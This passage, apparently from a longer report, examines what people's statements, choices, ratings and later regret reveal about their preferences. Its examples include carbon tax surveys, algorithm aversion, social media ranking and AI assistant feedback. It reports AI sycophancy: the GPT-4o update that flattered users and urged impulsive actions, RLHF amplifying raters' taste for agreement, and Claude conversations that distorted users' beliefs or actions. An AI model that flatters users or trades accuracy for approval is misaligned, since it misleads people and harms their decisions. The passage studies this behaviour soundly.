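Douenne and Fabre report that the vast majority of respondents worried about climate change and supported other policies, such as public investment. French opposition to carbon taxes is also not always so strong. In surveys before and after the protests, about half the population accepted an unspecified increase. A system that inferred people's ends from their answers about the tax in early 2019 would have concluded that few of them cared about emissions.

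### How beliefs affect support

People who expect to gain from the tax are more likely to support it. But this doesn't show that the belief causes the support, because people who already dislike the tax may persuade themselves that they would lose. To test whether the belief affects support, Douenne and Fabre needed something that changed people's beliefs at random.

They described versions of the reform that paid the dividend only to the bottom 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of people by income. A respondent at the 35th percentile had an equal chance of seeing the 30% version, which would pay her nothing, and the 40% version, which would pay her €270 a year. Chance therefore decided whether the version she saw would pay her, and this changed what she believed about her own gain.

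The effect of the belief is calculated as a ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eligibility raises the share of people who think they wouldn't lose by 20 percentage points and the share who accept the tax by 11 points. If eligibility affects acceptance only through this belief, then for every 20 people whose belief changed, 11 changed their answer, so the belief raises acceptance by 11/20, or 55 points. The actual estimate was 57 points.

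A second method gave 52 points. Douenne and Fabre used each household's heating, home size and driving to estimate its gain, then told respondents whether they would probably win or lose. Households with estimated gains just above and just below zero are almost identical but received opposite messages, so comparing them gives an estimate of the effect of the belief.

To test the role of perceived effectiveness, the researchers told a random half of respondents that scientists agree a carbon tax would reduce pollution. In the main estimate, believing that the tax would work raised acceptance by 48 points. But the message changed the beliefs of only about 5% of people, so this figure is very uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 93 points. A comparison of believers with non-believers, adjusted for other characteristics, gave 39 points. In their summary of the published paper, Douenne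 and Fabre give the effects as 50 points for personal gain and 40 for effectiveness.

These effects are large but need careful interpretation. "Acceptance" here means any answer other than "no", so it includes people with no opinion. The estimates also describe the people whose beliefs changed, who may differ from firm opponents. Eligibility could also raise acceptance because people may think a scheme fairer when it includes people like them. Part of the 57 points would then reflect views of fairness rather than expected gain.

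The 2020 paper also predicts that approval would reach 90% if everyone held correct beliefs about the tax. This prediction is much less certain than the estimates for the separate beliefs. For the belief that the tax helps the poor, which no message changed, it relies on comparing people who already held different views, and some of them may have held those views because of their attitude to the tax. The published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), says more cautiously in its abstract that changing beliefs can substantially increase support.

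### Why information moved few people

Even if a false belief causes the opposition, that belief can be hard to correct. Douenne and Fabre told respondents that a household like theirs would gain (or lose) in five cases out of six. They had confirmed this figure by testing the prediction on households whose true gains they could calculate. Only 12% of the people who expected to lose changed their minds after learning that they would probably gain, compared with 82% of those who expected to gain and learned that they would probably lose.

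Douenne and Fabre checked whether respondents knew something about their own fuel use that the calculation missed. They looked at the 28% of respondents whose predicted gain or loss was large, for whom the prediction was right 99% of the time. These respondents were just as hard to convince.

Distrust of the researchers can produce this asymmetry even in a respondent who reasons correctly. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the researchers are honest, in which case their message is right five times in six. If they are not honest, she thinks, they are promoting the tax and tell every respondent to expect a gain. If she starts with a 30% chance of gaining, being told that she will gain should raise it to only 40%, so she still expects to lose. If she fully trusted the researchers, it should rise to 68%.

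Now suppose that she starts out believing she has a 70% chance of gaining and gets bad news. Researchers who were promoting the tax would never have sent it, so the message must be honest, and her estimate should fall to 32%. Given her suspicion, she is right to believe the bad news and doubt the good news.

Douenne and Fabre favour a different explanation, *motivated reasoning*, in which people judge information by whether it supports what they already think. People who had approved of the tax were about 16 points more likely to correct their beliefs than those who had rejected it. Members of the Yellow Vests were about 17 points less likely to do so than the movement's opponents. The gap between supporters and opponents of the tax was also wider among educated people, who may be better at finding reasons to dismiss unwelcome evidence.

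These patterns fit distrust too, because Yellow Vests supporters distrust the government more than other people do. The published abstract lists distrust, uncertainty and motivated reasoning as possible explanations, without choosing between them. Uncertainty could matter because someone who isn't sure how the tax would affect her and dislikes losses more than she likes gains may report a cautious estimate instead of an average one.

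There was also a good reason to doubt the promised payment. The French government had used most of the revenue from earlier increases in the carbon tax to fund its budget. Take a person living alone who would pay €86 a year more for energy and get €110 back. If the government pays, she gains €24, and if it doesn't, she loses €86. If p is the chance that it pays, the tax is worth having only when

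24p − 86(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 0.78. She can understand the policy perfectly, want lower emissions and still reject it because she is only 70% sure of the payment, unless she values the lower emissions enough to make up the difference. Her doubts would be quite ordinary. Douenne and Fabre cite a survey by Sapienza and Zingales in which 51% of Americans did not trust the government to pay such a dividend.

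### Where governments already pay the money back

Real payments should show people whether the government will keep its promise. Canada introduced a federal carbon tax with household rebates in 2019, and about 80% of households got back more than they paid. Support for the tax hardly changed between February 2019 and May 2020. It moved by less than two percentage points in Ontario and rose by five points, to 32%, in Saskatchewan.

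One reason is that many people didn't notice the money, which arrived as an income tax credit. Soon after the first rebates, only 55% of people surveyed in Ontario knew they had received one, compared with 75% in Saskatchewan. On average, respondents underestimated the amount by 32% in Ontario and 40% in Saskatchewan.

Researchers then showed a random half of 605 respondents in these two provinces their own rebate on a mock tax form. Respondents who saw the form raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive of the tax. They became more likely to think that it cost them more than they got back, with the strongest reaction among Conservative voters. The form showed what each household received but not what it paid in tax, so respondents could still assume that their costs were high.

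Switzerland has returned carbon tax revenue to residents since 2008, as a discount on their health insurance. In 2019 the discount was worth 5.35 francs a month, but 85% of people surveyed didn't know about it. Telling people about the discount raised support for the existing tax modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and had no detectable effect on support for a higher tax.

The two countries show that a government can keep its promise for years without earning trust if people don't see that it has, and that beliefs about money are only part of the explanation. In Ontario, 75% of Liberal voters supported carbon pricing at the end of the period, compared with 32% of Conservatives, and such differences remained when researchers accounted for how much the tax cost each person. Party loyalty may affect whom people believe, but it may also reflect a dislike of taxes that no rebate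 would remove.

For the French tax, false or doubtful beliefs explain a large part of the conflict, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. Many opponents kept their beliefs when researchers tried to change them, so we don't know how they would choose if they trusted the policy.

### Choosing a person over a better machine

The term *algorithm aversion* comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the future predictions of a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had first seen the algorithm make predictions were less confident in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

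Losing confidence faster is not always an error. The patient in the earlier example needs a trust above 0.75 to choose the machine over the doctor. Suppose she starts with a trust of 0.9 and sees one wrong diagnosis. The machine makes errors 10% of the time if its makers' description is true and 50% of the time if it is false, so her trust should fall to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.64

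One mistake is enough to justify switching to the doctor. If she knows from long experience that the doctor is right 80% of the time, one mistake by him tells her almost nothing new.

But a single correct diagnosis by the machine should then raise her trust to 0.76, which is enough for her to switch back. She should not keep avoiding a machine after watching it do better over many cases. Dietvorst and colleagues observed something much closer to this continued avoidance, which is why they call it erroneous. That judgment still requires the algorithm's past record to be a fair guide to its future performance.

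Later research found that people are not averse to algorithms in general. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. It found that people tend to prefer AI when they see it as more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a human. For example, they may accept an algorithm's sales forecast but want a doctor to look at a mole.

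The first condition is about beliefs. If people chose only by capability, the conflict would disappear once we knew which option they thought more capable. The second condition mixes a belief with a value, since a patient may want personal treatment for its own sake or because she expects it to be more accurate.

The meta-analysis can't separate these two motives. MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders rated each study's setting for the AI's capability and the need for personal treatment, so the ratings describe how the task looked to outsiders rather than what each participant believed when choosing. To show that people's beliefs explain their choices, researchers would need to measure both in the same people.

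The average aversion is also small. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects from about 76,000 people, estimates it at 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means the average rating of the human option is higher than about 58% of ratings of the AI option. The meta-analysis also found that resistance to AI depends strongly on the setting, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

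*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary by the American Marketing Association, reports that people prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but rate AI advice just as highly when they only evaluate it. Someone paid to compare medical answers for a preference dataset only evaluates them, so her ratings might not show the distrust she would feel as a patient.

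### What happens when the stakes rise

*When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert. They were less willing to use it when the decision had serious consequences.

A fixed level of distrust can't explain this. Suppose a wrong diagnosis does H units of harm. The patient expects H × (1 − the machine's expected accuracy) units of harm from the machine and 0.2H from the doctor. Raising H multiplies both by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is smaller. A fixed value for human care can't explain it either, because that value matters less as H grows, which should push people towards the machine.

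Something else must therefore change with the stakes. People may look harder for reasons to doubt the machine, or give more weight to the possibility that it fails badly. They may also want human care more when they are frightened, or want someone to hold responsible. The first two explanations concern trust, and the last two concern what people value. The published summary of the experiment doesn't show which of these applied.

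Whatever the reason, avoiding a more accurate machine risks more harm as the stakes rise. A patient who wants human care more in serious cases may accept that risk knowingly. But if she avoids the machine only because she distrusts it more in those cases, her distrust harms her most where accuracy matters most to her.

### Low trust and the dislike of betrayal

A person may refuse to rely on someone because she expects him to let her down. She may also refuse because being let down by a person would hurt more than losing the same amount by bad luck. This second motive is called *betrayal aversion*. Evidence that he is reliable would address the first motive, but only partly address the second.

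Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, designed an experiment to separate the two. A participant chose between a guaranteed $10 and a risky option that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, a lottery decided the result. In the *trust game*, a second participant decided whether to give them both $15 or to keep $22 and leave the first participant $8.

The researchers asked each participant for her *minimum acceptable probability*, the lowest probability of the good result at which she would take the risk over the certain $10. The true probability was already fixed or depended on what the other participants chose. If it was at least as high as her minimum, she took the risk, and otherwise she got $10. Her answer couldn't change the true probability, so she had no reason to misstate her minimum.

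This is meant to remove trust from the answer. A suspicious participant and a trusting one may disagree about how many people are honest, but they can still agree on how many would have to be honest to make the risk worth taking. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would state m such that

10 = 15m + 8(1 − m)

which gives m = 2/7, or about 0.29.

The average answer was 0.37 in the simple lottery, 0.32 in a lottery that also determined the pay of a second person who made no decision, and 0.54 in the trust game. The comparison between the last two matters most, because the payoffs to both people were the same and only the cause of the result differed.

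We can express the gap in dollars if we assume people value each dollar equally. With a minimum of 0.32, the bad result is worth $7.65 to the participant, close to the $8 it pays. With a minimum of 0.54, it is worth only $4.13. On these figures, betrayal makes the bad result about $3.50 worse for her, beyond the money she loses. The experiment was small, with about 30 decision-makers in each version, but *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues) found the same general pattern in six countries, including Brazil, China and Turkey.

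The same gap could have other causes. Bohnet and Zeckhauser note that participants might dislike giving up control, judging a stranger's character, or depending on his kindness. They prefer betrayal as the explanation partly because in other experiments employers pay to punish workers who abuse their trust.

A more serious problem is that the measure may not remove trust. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, point out that a participant's guess about the true probability is irrelevant only if she considers each possible value separately. Many people don't reason this way when they face unknown odds. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* found that people state lower minimums when their prospects are worse. So participants in the trust game may have stated higher minimums simply because they expected more than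 29% of their partners to be honest.

Li and colleagues used a different method with 248 students. They offered each student a bet on an uncertain event and found the odds at which a bet with known odds was equally attractive. The uncertain event was the letter on a hidden card, a stranger's choice of snack, or a stranger's choice in a trust game. By comparing several bets, they measured each student's attitude to unknown odds without needing to know how likely the student thought the events were. Students were no more averse to uncertainty about betrayal in the trust game than to uncertainty about snacks, and they were less averse to either than to uncertainty about the hidden card.

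*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports a similar result from two studies with 841 people. When the average perceived chance of winning was the same in the trust game and the lottery, participants were more willing to take a risk on a person than on the lottery.

Li and colleagues did find that in trust games people respond too little to how likely the good result is. They act as if every probability were closer to one half. With the average amount of this *insensitivity* in their trust game, someone who believes the chance is p acts as if it were about

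0.5 + 0.72 × (p − 0.5)

If the patient did the same with the makers' description, her trust would have to be about 0.85 before she acted as if it were 0.75. At 0.8, she would still choose the doctor, even though the machine would be the better choice by her own estimate. This failure to act fully on the trust she has would look like distrust or a dislike of betrayal, but it is different from both.

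Even if betrayal aversion is real, it is unlikely to explain why people avoid machines. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental financial market in which a human adviser and an algorithmic one posed the same risk of betrayal. Participants were reluctant to rely on the human, which cost them 20% of their later earnings, but showed no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025), participants in a trust game faced either a person or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as people did. They trusted the person less, even after the researchers allowed for their beliefs and their attitudes to unknown odds, and their faces showed more anger.

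On this evidence, a dislike of betrayal should make the patient favour the machine over the doctor. It could work against the machine only if she thinks its makers, or the hospital that bought it to save money, might betray her. A dislike of betrayal fits the carbon tax better, because a government can break its promise to pay the dividend. If the person living alone would feel a broken promise as an extra loss of €50, she would need to be 85% sure of the payment, up from 78%. Paying the dividend before raising the tax would remove that risk, but a leaflet about average gains would not.

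### Warranted and unwarranted distrust

When a choice depends on trust, we still have to ask whether the distrust is reasonable. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, defines under-reliance as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well. By this definition, refusing a good machine is a mistake only if the person had credible evidence that it was good.

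Distrust is *warranted* if it fits the person's evidence, and *unwarranted* if that evidence supports more trust than she gives. As under Bernheim's test for mistakes, warranted distrust can still turn out to be wrong.

When people distrust a means for good reason, their distrust is evidence about how well it works. Suppose a machine diagnoses patients correctly 90% of the time in general but only 70% of the time at one clinic, which has old scanners. Patients there have heard about its mistakes and choose the doctor, who is right 80% of the time. A developer who treats their choices as errors and steers them to the machine lowers the accuracy of their diagnoses by ten percentage points. He also ignores his best evidence that something is wrong at that clinic.

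Unwarranted distrust is an error, and it can do just as much harm. If patients at another clinic avoid a machine that works, despite having seen good evidence that it does, they also lose ten points of accuracy, and the record of choices looks the same at both clinics.

Distrust can also be partly warranted. Suppose the evidence supports a trust of 0.7 and a patient has only 0.5. She trusts the machine too little, but correcting this wouldn't change her choice, because she needs more than 0.75 to prefer the machine. An observer who notices her mistake would therefore be wrong to conclude that she ought to use the machine.

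Not all refusals are about trust. Irlenbusch notes that people may resist AI on grounds of dignity or personal agency, and that we can't tell from use alone whether someone's trust is at the right level. To tell distrust from these other objections, researchers would need to know how likely each person thinks each option is to succeed and what evidence she has seen, and then randomly vary the evidence or the cause of the result.

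| Reason for refusing the machine | Her estimate of its accuracy | What would change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted distrust | Low, and fits what she has seen | Good evidence from a source she has reason to believe |
| Unwarranted distrust | Lower than her evidence supports | Help in understanding the evidence, if she accepts it |
| Dislike of betrayal by its makers | May be accurate | The same odds of success with nobody who could break a promise |
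| Value placed on human care | May be accurate | A large enough gap in accuracy |

Varying the source of the evidence would probably be most useful. If a patient rejects the makers' figures but accepts the same figures from an independent hospital, she was most likely being careful about whom to believe. In France, researchers could ask an organisation opposed to the tax to check the calculation and tell respondents that they would gain. The suspicious respondent in the earlier example should then believe it, because an opponent has no reason to exaggerate her gain. A respondent who is protecting her opinion would tend to find a reason to doubt this source too.

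Researchers should also give some people bad news, and record both how far each person's estimate moves and whether her choice changes. A patient whose trust rises from 0.5 to 0.7 has responded to the evidence even though she still sees the doctor. If researchers recorded only her choice, they would count her with the patients who ignored the evidence.

Finally, someone has to check how well the means works for the people concerned. For the machine, this requires comparing its diagnoses with confirmed results at each clinic, and for the tax, comparing what each household paid with what it received. National averages aren't enough, because a person's distrust may rest on something true about her own clinic or heating bill.

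## Which record to believe: statements, choices, ratings or later regret

To learn what patients want, a developer depends on records of what they say and do, because checking a machine's diagnoses clinic by clinic shows only how well the machine works. A patient can leave four kinds of record: a statement of what she wants, a choice between options, a rating of an answer she has just received, and a judgement, such as regret, after she has acted on that answer.

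The views discussed so far differ on which records to believe, partly on principle. Experiments can't settle that disagreement of principle, but they can show where the records conflict and the errors each is prone to.

### Written instructions against past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked whether an AI agent serves people better when given their instructions or their past choices. In their experiment, 267 American adults first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on the screen, they then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonuses could depend on the agent's picks or their own, so they had a reason to write useful instructions and to choose sincerely.

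The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 one kind of record at a time and counted how many of the new choices it predicted correctly.

| What the agent had | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Two of her earlier choices, from the less obvious pairs | About 71% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

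The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically clear but small, about one extra correct prediction in 33. It seems to arise because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and people whose instructions resembled Claude's had a smaller gap between their two agents. But Claude's instructions summarized choices, so although they show that text can hold the information, they don't show that people could have stated it unaided.

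Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people who showed a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Someone with this pattern might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so under the independence rule the preference should stay the same. Among people who never reversed, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal, up to a maximum of four, was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given choices. These estimates put choices about seven points ahead for someone with four reversals.

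Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But someone who regards these reversals as mistakes could say the agent with choices has an advantage partly because it copies those mistakes. Experiments that show people their own violations of independence haven't settled whether those violations are mistakes.

Participants couldn't tell which record suited them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people let the more accurate one decide for them, which is not clearly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. A developer who gives an agent both records doesn't remove the problem, because the model then determines which one to follow. When instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the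 instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

The experiment also measures an agent's success by whether it matches what the person later chooses. A person who wrote down how she would rather choose, and then chose differently, would therefore count as badly served by her instructions. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her instructions and choices differ, for example because she is impatient or wants to look good.

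The wish to look good may explain a result in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026). Users named urgency as the main reason they wanted AI to help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. The researchers propose that urgent emails come to mind easily, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. These users were wrong about why they chose, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about what they wanted. A patient may misreport her reasons for choosing a doctor and still be right that she wants an accurate diagnosis.

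### Clicks against what users say they want

Participants in the lottery experiment compared two options and had money at stake. Most behaviour that online platforms record is much less deliberate. Social media companies rank posts by predicted *engagement*, which means replies, shares, likes and time spent looking.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. For each user they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

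Overall, users valued the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Choosing a feed by time spent would therefore favour the engagement ranking, even though users say they value its political tweets modestly less.

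Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common in both feeds.

Stated preferences can also conflict with ends. A user may want to understand politics and still say yes mainly to tweets she agrees with. The survey asked her about each tweet, which is a means, not about what she wanted from the site.

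In the Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, by contrast, ranking by engagement showed users more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a considered preference and not just an automatic bias. If so, ranking by stated preferences would reduce racial and religious favouritism but strengthen political favouritism.

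The third feed provides only limited evidence. The engagement ranking had selected about half of the available tweets, and polite tweets from opponents may have been rare among them. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. If we judge feeds by what users say they want, the feed built from their answers is bound to score best, just as using later choices as the standard favored past choices in the lottery experiment.

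Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a newer study that asked about ends more directly, by surveying 715 X users about 19 broad values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers then compared each user's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, with the feed of accounts the user follows. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

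*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that the mismatch was greatest for Democrats. Its explanation, which the researchers say still needs a causal test, is that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm treats each reply as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. If it is right, the engagement record fails because the algorithm counts a reply that means "this is wrong" the same way as one that means "I want more of this".

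The lottery and social media results are compatible. A paid choice between two described options is a deliberate comparison, whereas a reply to a post is a reaction to whatever was on the screen. Evidence that considered choices are a better guide to what people want than written instructions therefore gives little support to a system that learns from clicks.

### Approval of answers that agree

*Sycophancy* in an AI system is a tendency to affirm what the user believes or feels, even when this conflicts with accuracy or good judgement. It can arise when users reward means that conflict with their ends. Suppose a patient wants to know what is causing her headaches and is convinced they are migraines. She gives a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with her and a thumbs-down to one that says her symptoms fit something else. If she is wrong, her ratings favour the answer that keeps her from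 learning the cause.

The thumbs-up, like her choice of doctor, doesn't show whether she reasoned badly about the symptoms, distrusted the assistant that corrected her, valued feeling supported, or wanted reassurance all along.

OpenAI met this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

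Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, with good results for ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on the kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

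OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Both documents are the company's early accounts of its own mistake. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

### How a mild preference for agreement becomes a strong one

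Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify a small bias in ratings. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model.) In an idealised version of this training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores and ∝ means "is proportional to".

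Suppose the model agrees with the patient's false belief 30% of the time before this training. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, so the agreeing answer's Bradley-Terry score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
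| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Raters who prefer agreement only 60% of the time can therefore produce a model that agrees almost always. This example assumes that all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(β × score) than correcting answers, among the answers the original model would give. When training is weak, comparing average scores is enough. When it is strong, a few answers with very high scores can dominate and reverse the direction of the effect.

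The scores don't always tilt toward agreement when a majority of raters prefer it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 90% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerous. Because the formula averages log-odds, the one strong rejection slightly outweighs the nine weak preferences.

To see how often public reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers optimised more strongly, by picking the best-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates, sycophancy rose on those questions and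 fell on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they hold the misconceptions those questions contain. If so, a user's thumbs-up would be a poorer guide than a rating from someone who didn't ask the question, but nobody has tested this yet.

They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%. But someone has to know which beliefs are false, and the ratings don't contain that information.

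### When users come to regret an answer

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that users' approval differs from their later judgement. They used an AI classifier to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead her to hand over decisions and actions that depend on her values. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships, at around 8%.

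The approval figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the average share of thumbs-up ratings in the whole sample with the share in conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and with the share in conversations that showed signs that distortion had happened.

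| What the conversation could distort | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

In typical cases from the last row, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me".

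This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers often identified a distorted judgement or action because the user had expressed regret, and users who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The table also compares different conversations, so it doesn't show the same person changing their mind. It does show that users often approve of a kind of exchange that some of them later regret, but not how many regret it.

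The row on beliefs is more troubling for anyone who relies on later judgement. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes to have acted on it, still approved of the conversation more than average. People can't regret a mistake they don't know about, so a patient who accepts a wrong diagnosis and never learns the right one will rate the consultation as highly at follow-up as she did at first.

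Sharma and colleagues also caution that the high approval "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer". They don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who asks what she should do and gets a direct answer may have received what she wanted. A rating can't distinguish her from someone who would have preferred help making up her own mind and would have said so if the assistant had asked.

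The researchers then tested whether a reward model for training Claude gives such answers higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a judgement or confirm a doubtful claim, and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model labelled whether each answer supported the user's loss of control. If the reward model scored these harmful answers higher, they should have become more common as the researchers picked the best-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, but their frequency did not change much.

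Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may explain why it did not share the tilt in users' ratings. But it did not protect against that tilt either. The prompts were artificial, and the labels were noisy because the labelling model sometimes judged two answers differently for no apparent reason. Both problems could have made a real preference in either direction harder to see.

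### What a follow-up can and can't correct

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate their conversations with a language model immediately and again later. Of 182 conversations, 71 had both ratings. Only trust changed significantly, mostly downwards. The evidence for this change is weak (p = .045) because the researchers tested several kinds of rating, and one could reach this level by chance.

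The interviews are more useful because they show why people revised their ratings. Some had run the model's code or tried its idea. Others had consulted another model, a website or a person, or had seen a message that reminded them of the advice. A revision after a failed test reflects new evidence about the answer, but whether someone sees a reminder has little to do with how good the answer was.

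Using a means can also change what a person wants. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people first said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned each person a partner, not always the kind they had chosen. Afterwards, people who had talked to an AI rated it as more supportive than they had expected, and 70.1% chose an AI for a future conversation of this kind. They may have corrected a false belief about AI or acquired a taste for it. A clinic that sent patients to an AI and then asked whether they approved would face the same ambiguity, because the patients' approval would be informed by experience but the clinic would have helped to create it.

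### Ratings with no preference behind them

All of these comparisons assume that a rating expresses a preference, even a hasty one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that the same person may give nearly unrelated answers to the same question months apart.

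Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. On scales of about 100 points, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs from PRISM, a set of rated chatbot conversations, and in 36% of pairs from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

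The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where identical material had received very different ratings. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, as with "Hello". Another 14 seemed to show a preference the person had formed on the spot, such as two different ratings of a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These proportions describe only ratings that were already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' own classification.

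In PluriHarms, inconsistent ratings shifted the results instead of cancelling out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

That figure needs some care because removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. Raters who put almost everything near the top of the scale will look consistent because they have little room to vary, and this could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Raters can also be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

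Filtering out people who answer inconsistently could remove some of the most careful ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On six repeated cases, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case had more considerations on each side. People who took more factors into account gave less stable answers, and so did people who took longer to decide, though to a lesser extent, which carelessness alone would not explain.

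Some participants also relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. They think the answer depends on why the person changed, but the record of choices doesn't include the reason.

### A comparison with all four records

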